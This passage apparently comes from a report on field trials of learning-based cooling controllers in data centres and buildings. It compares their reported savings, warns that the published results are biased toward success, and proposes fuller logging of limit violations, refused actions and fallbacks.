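| Plant | several unnamed Google data centres | one Google server floor | chiller plants at a university and a mixed-use building | two server rooms in China |
| Duration | nine months on the graph | about a day per test | three months per site | over 2,000 hours in 2024 |
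| Agent's authority | cooling plant settings, in a narrow range | fan speeds and valves | 12 setpoints and equipment counts | fan speeds and valves of 4 to 11 units |
| Comparison | the plants' own past | a week of existing control | alternate days | periods with similar server load |
| Savings | about 30% of energy per ton of cooling | 6 to 9% of floor-cooling cost | 9% and 13% of chiller plant energy | 14 to 21% of air-unit energy relative to server energy |
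| Limit violations | not given | not given | rate similar to the incumbent's, shown for one site | none observed |
| Refused actions | not given | not given | not counted | not given |
| Fallback use | not given | not given | mentioned but not counted | not given |

The savings in the table aren't comparable, because each percentage refers to a different part of the cooling system, and each AI system replaced a different control method. The percentages therefore don't show that Google's agent was about three times as good as BCOOLER.

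None of the four teams reports a fallback that failed, but without knowing how often the fallbacks had to act, we can't tell whether they were reliable or just rarely needed. All four systems cooled buildings or servers, so their results are weak evidence about a chemical reactor, where a wrong temperature can start a reaction that no cooling setpoint can stop.

### Why the published record probably looks too good

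Two recent reviews describe a shortage of field evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployed cooling agents lags behind the development of new algorithms. Rawat's broader review, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026), finds few field applications outside games, robotics and language model training, and few of those applications are adequately documented.

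Published results are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose ten plants try an agent and save 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18 percent. The average saving is 9 percent, but if only the three most successful plants publish, the published average is 16 percent. Plants where operators switched the agent off after a month are the least likely to publish, but their records would be the most useful for designing limits.

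Developers also tend to choose favourable places for a first trial. Rawat describes an example from outside industrial control, a learned system that orders stock for the online retailer Alibaba. A pilot on a hand-picked tenth of the international products cut the time goods spent in stock by 9.5 days. When the company extended the system to all its international products, the reduction was one day. The two figures come from different methods of comparison, which may explain part of the gap, but the choice of products probably does too.

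In all four cooling studies, people who built the system also measured its results. They had good reason to measure savings carefully and less reason to count events that reflected badly on the system. The papers on BCOOLER and the Chinese data centre each have co-authors from a company involved in the project. The trials would not have happened without those companies, and their involvement doesn't make the numbers wrong.

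Counts of refused actions are also easy to misread. If a filter rejects 400 requests in three months, the agent may be performing poorly, the limits may be too tight, or the filter may be working as intended. A company that publishes the count has to explain it, which it can avoid by reporting only savings.

Even an honest report of zero violations can leave out near misses. On the example loop, one agent might never let the water exceed 8.5 °C while another lets it reach 9.9 °C forty times a year, yet neither violates the 10 °C limit. A small sensor error or a slow chiller would probably cause violations under the second agent but not the first.

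Rawat gives an example of better reporting from video compression. A learned controller decided how much data to spend on each frame, with a limit on the total for each video. Its developers reported how often it exceeded that limit on 3,062 test videos, and by how much. The learned controller went over the limit on about 20 percent of the videos, and by more than 5 percent on about 2 percent of them. The conventional controller went over on 64 percent, and by more than 5 percent on about 6 percent. These numbers were easy to collect because an oversized video does no damage and can be encoded again.

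A cooling plant can't repeat the same weather, but it can log every control decision. At one decision every five minutes, that is about 26,000 in three months. For each one, the plant can record whether the filter changed the action and which limit was responsible. It can also record the cause and length of every fallback and the highest temperature reached during it.
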